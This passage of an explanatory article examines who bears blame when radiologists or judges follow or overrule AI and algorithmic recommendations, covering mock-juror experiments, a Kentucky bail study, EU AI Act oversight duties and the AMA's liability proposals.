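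Fewer participants found against the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate, which gave them some of this missing context. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports that radiologists faced harsher judgements when the AI had disagreed with them, and that providing error rates softened those judgements. A hospital that has measured how often its tool raises false alarms could use the figure to defend a doctor who reasonably dismissed a flag, but the figure could hurt the defence if the tool's flags are usually right.

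Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the experiment is good evidence that an AI's flag changes how lay people judge the same mistake. It can't predict how often radiologists would lose in court, because real jurors hear expert witnesses and lawyers for both sides, receive instructions from a judge, and discuss the case before voting. Many claims also settle before trial. The findings could still matter in those cases, because defense lawyers who expect a hostile jury may agree to larger settlements.

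### A second look

How the radiologist reads the scan also affects how jurors judge a miss. In a follow-up experiment by the same team, described by Penn State, 282 people read about a brain scan that an AI had flagged as abnormal. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist looked at it before seeing the AI's result and again afterward. In both versions, the radiologist found no bleed. Nearly 75% of participants said the radiologist who looked once had failed in their duty of care, compared with about 53% for the one who looked twice.

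In the head-scan design described earlier, the radiologist answers first and reconsiders after seeing the flag, so it should give some of the same protection. However, a majority of jurors still blamed the radiologist who had looked twice. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes longer and that each practice has to weigh this against the lower legal risk. The experiment didn't test whether a second look catches more bleeds. A radiologist who glances at the scan again only to satisfy a future jury might reduce their legal risk without helping the patient.

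### How a recommendation protected Kentucky's judges

A recommendation can also make a risky decision safer for the person who makes it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail cases in Kentucky from March 2011 to June 2013. Court officers scored each arrested person on a checklist and spoke to a judge by phone. The officer could tell the judge whether the person's risk of missing court or being arrested again was low, moderate or high, and the judge decided on bail within minutes.

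In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring method stayed the same. Judges could overrule the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Judges who already knew the risk level learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation, so their decisions should not have changed if they treated it only as a prediction. But decisions without money bail rose about 15 percentage points from 31% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

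The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some of the rise could reflect new information. Albright separated the two effects as follows.

1. High risk began at 14 points on the checklist, so defendants with 13 points received a lenient recommendation and those with 14 did not. After the law, being just below the line raised the chance of a lenient decision by 12.7 percentage points.
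2. Before the law, when there were no recommendations, the same comparison gave 6.5 points. That gap came from the "high risk" label and differences in criminal record. Subtracting it leaves 6.2 points.
3. The line between low and moderate risk changed the label but not the recommendation. Comparing its effect before and after the law suggested that judges had already used risk levels in about 80% of cases.
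4. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points received a lenient decision, so this is an increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge could expect if a release went badly. In a simplified model, a judge demands money bail when:

chance of misconduct × blame for releasing > chance of detention × cost of detaining

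Blame here means the damage to the judge's reputation if someone released without money bail commits misconduct. The cost of detaining also falls on the judge. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct and money bail has a 50% chance of leaving the defendant in jail. If the blame is 10 and the cost of detaining is 3 on the same scale, the left side is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the right side is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the judge demands money. If the judge can point to an official recommendation and the blame falls to 5, the left side drops to 1 and the judge releases the defendant without money bail, even though the predicted risk is still 20%.

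The clearest support comes from people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors on the checklist. A judge would have known they were low risk without the label, yet the share of lenient decisions for them also rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

Albright did not measure blame directly, and describes the results as "consistent with" reduced liability. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason. Some anecdotes fit the blame explanation. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man freed on low bail, which was inconsistent with the risk assessment, committed a lethal crime.

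Blame probably also depends on where the recommendation comes from. A recommendation seems to have protected Kentucky judges, while mock jurors gave radiologists little credit for agreeing with an AI. This might be because the judges could blame the state legislature, whereas a radiologist can point only to a product the hospital bought.

Whoever sets the cut-off for a recommendation also influences which decision feels safe. Kentucky set its cut-off at 14 points. About 90% of defendants scored below that, but judges had been giving only 32% a lenient decision. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points would have matched their existing practice. The higher cut-off encouraged many more releases without changing anyone's predicted risk. The earlier bail studies looked at a separate question, whether judges release the right people, and found that many choose poorly.

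### The power to overrule in EU law

The EU's AI Act will require developers to make overruling possible. Under Article 14, they must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of automation bias
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
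- stop it safely.

Article 26 adds a duty for organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This group includes systems for hiring and credit assessment. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

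Article 14 gives experts the means to overrule a system but does not specify who is liable if they are wrong. Doctors at a hospital with a legally compliant override button could therefore still be afraid to use it.

### The American Medical Association's proposal

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or other organisation requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors that result.

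The AMA's best argument is that doctors can't detect some of an AI's mistakes. An AI might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may have no way to check what data it received. An earlier AMA issue brief, which Vaidya (2026) covers in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, gives developers, healthcare organisations and physicians distinct responsibilities. In the brief, the AMA argues that physicians should not have to prevent AI from harming patients when so much is outside their control. But at an AMA panel reported by Medical Economics, one speaker said physicians should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". The speaker also called for mandatory disclosure by developers so that physicians know what the tools can do.

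The proposed shield would mainly protect doctors who follow a faulty recommendation. It would do less for a doctor who dismisses a correct flag, because the product worked and the doctor rejected its answer. If the law protects only doctors who follow the AI, following it becomes legally safer while overruling it stays as risky as before. To avoid encouraging over-reliance, the law would also have to protect a doctor who had good reasons to overrule the AI but turned out to be wrong.

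### Who should pay for a mistake?

Each group tends to favour rules that make someone else responsible. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes new monitoring of products already on sale if it adds burdens regardless of risk. Developers can also protect themselves through contracts. Bettelheim describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

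Developers also defend their algorithms outside court by citing the doctor's final say. Albright recalls that when researchers found racial bias in a healthcare algorithm in 2019, its developer replied that the recommendation was only one of many pieces of information used to select patients. The Kentucky results weaken this defence, because judges there also had other information and the final say, but the recommendation still changed their decisions.

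Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that American courts are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. Courts have set few malpractice precedents so far, so the table shows the incentives each arrangement would probably create.

| Who pays for a mistake | Likely effect on the expert | Likely effect on the employer and developer |
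|---|---|---|
| The expert | Follows flags or orders more tests, since both look careful | Both have less reason to improve the tool |
| The developer, if the expert used the tool as intended | Follows the tool, because overruling it is still risky | The developer improves the tool, but may also flag more doubtful cases |
| The employer, if it required the tool | Follows the employer's rules on overrides | The employer tests the tool first, but may discourage overrides or require more tests |
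| Each of them, for what they control | Weighs the evidence, if the law judges both kinds of mistake by the same standard | The developer discloses error rates, and the employer checks them locally |

Experts currently seem to get most of the blame. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently see physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argue that responsibility shifts unfairly to physicians because people think physicians control how the technology is used.

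One likely result is defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves. Suppose a doctor is nearly sure that a given type of flag is false, and only one in 1,000 is real. If a missed case does $200,000 of harm and a further scan costs $500, scanning all 1,000 patients costs $500,000 to prevent $200,000 of harm. The doctor does not pay for the scans but could be sued over the missed case, so ordering them all is safer for the doctor. Bernstein worries that such tests would raise costs and make patients anxious.

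Some extra tests are worthwhile, including a second look at disputed flags like Geneva's. A rule that fully protected doctors from lawsuits could remove a useful reason to check.

Moving the cost of missed bleeds to developers would create a similar problem. If developers didn't also pay for radiologists' time, they could reduce their own risk by making the software flag more scans. Radiologists would have more false alarms to review and might start to ignore the flags. Developers should therefore also have to publish their false-alarm rates, so that hospitals can avoid products that flag too many scans.

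Dividing responsibility by what each party controls gives the best incentives but is the hardest arrangement to enforce. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to get information about how an AI product works or to prove that it caused the harm. The companies and doctors involved may blame one another, and their contracts may already have shifted the liability. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework targets such contracts and mentions vendors' indemnification clauses, which decide who covers the other side's losses after a claim.

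A record of what the model received, what it recommended and why the expert disagreed would make mistakes easier to trace. The head-scan design already collects most of this, and a hospital could use the same log for internal reviews. But radiologists who expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read their reasons may write them with the lawyer in mind, and the hospital would then learn less about why they overruled the model.
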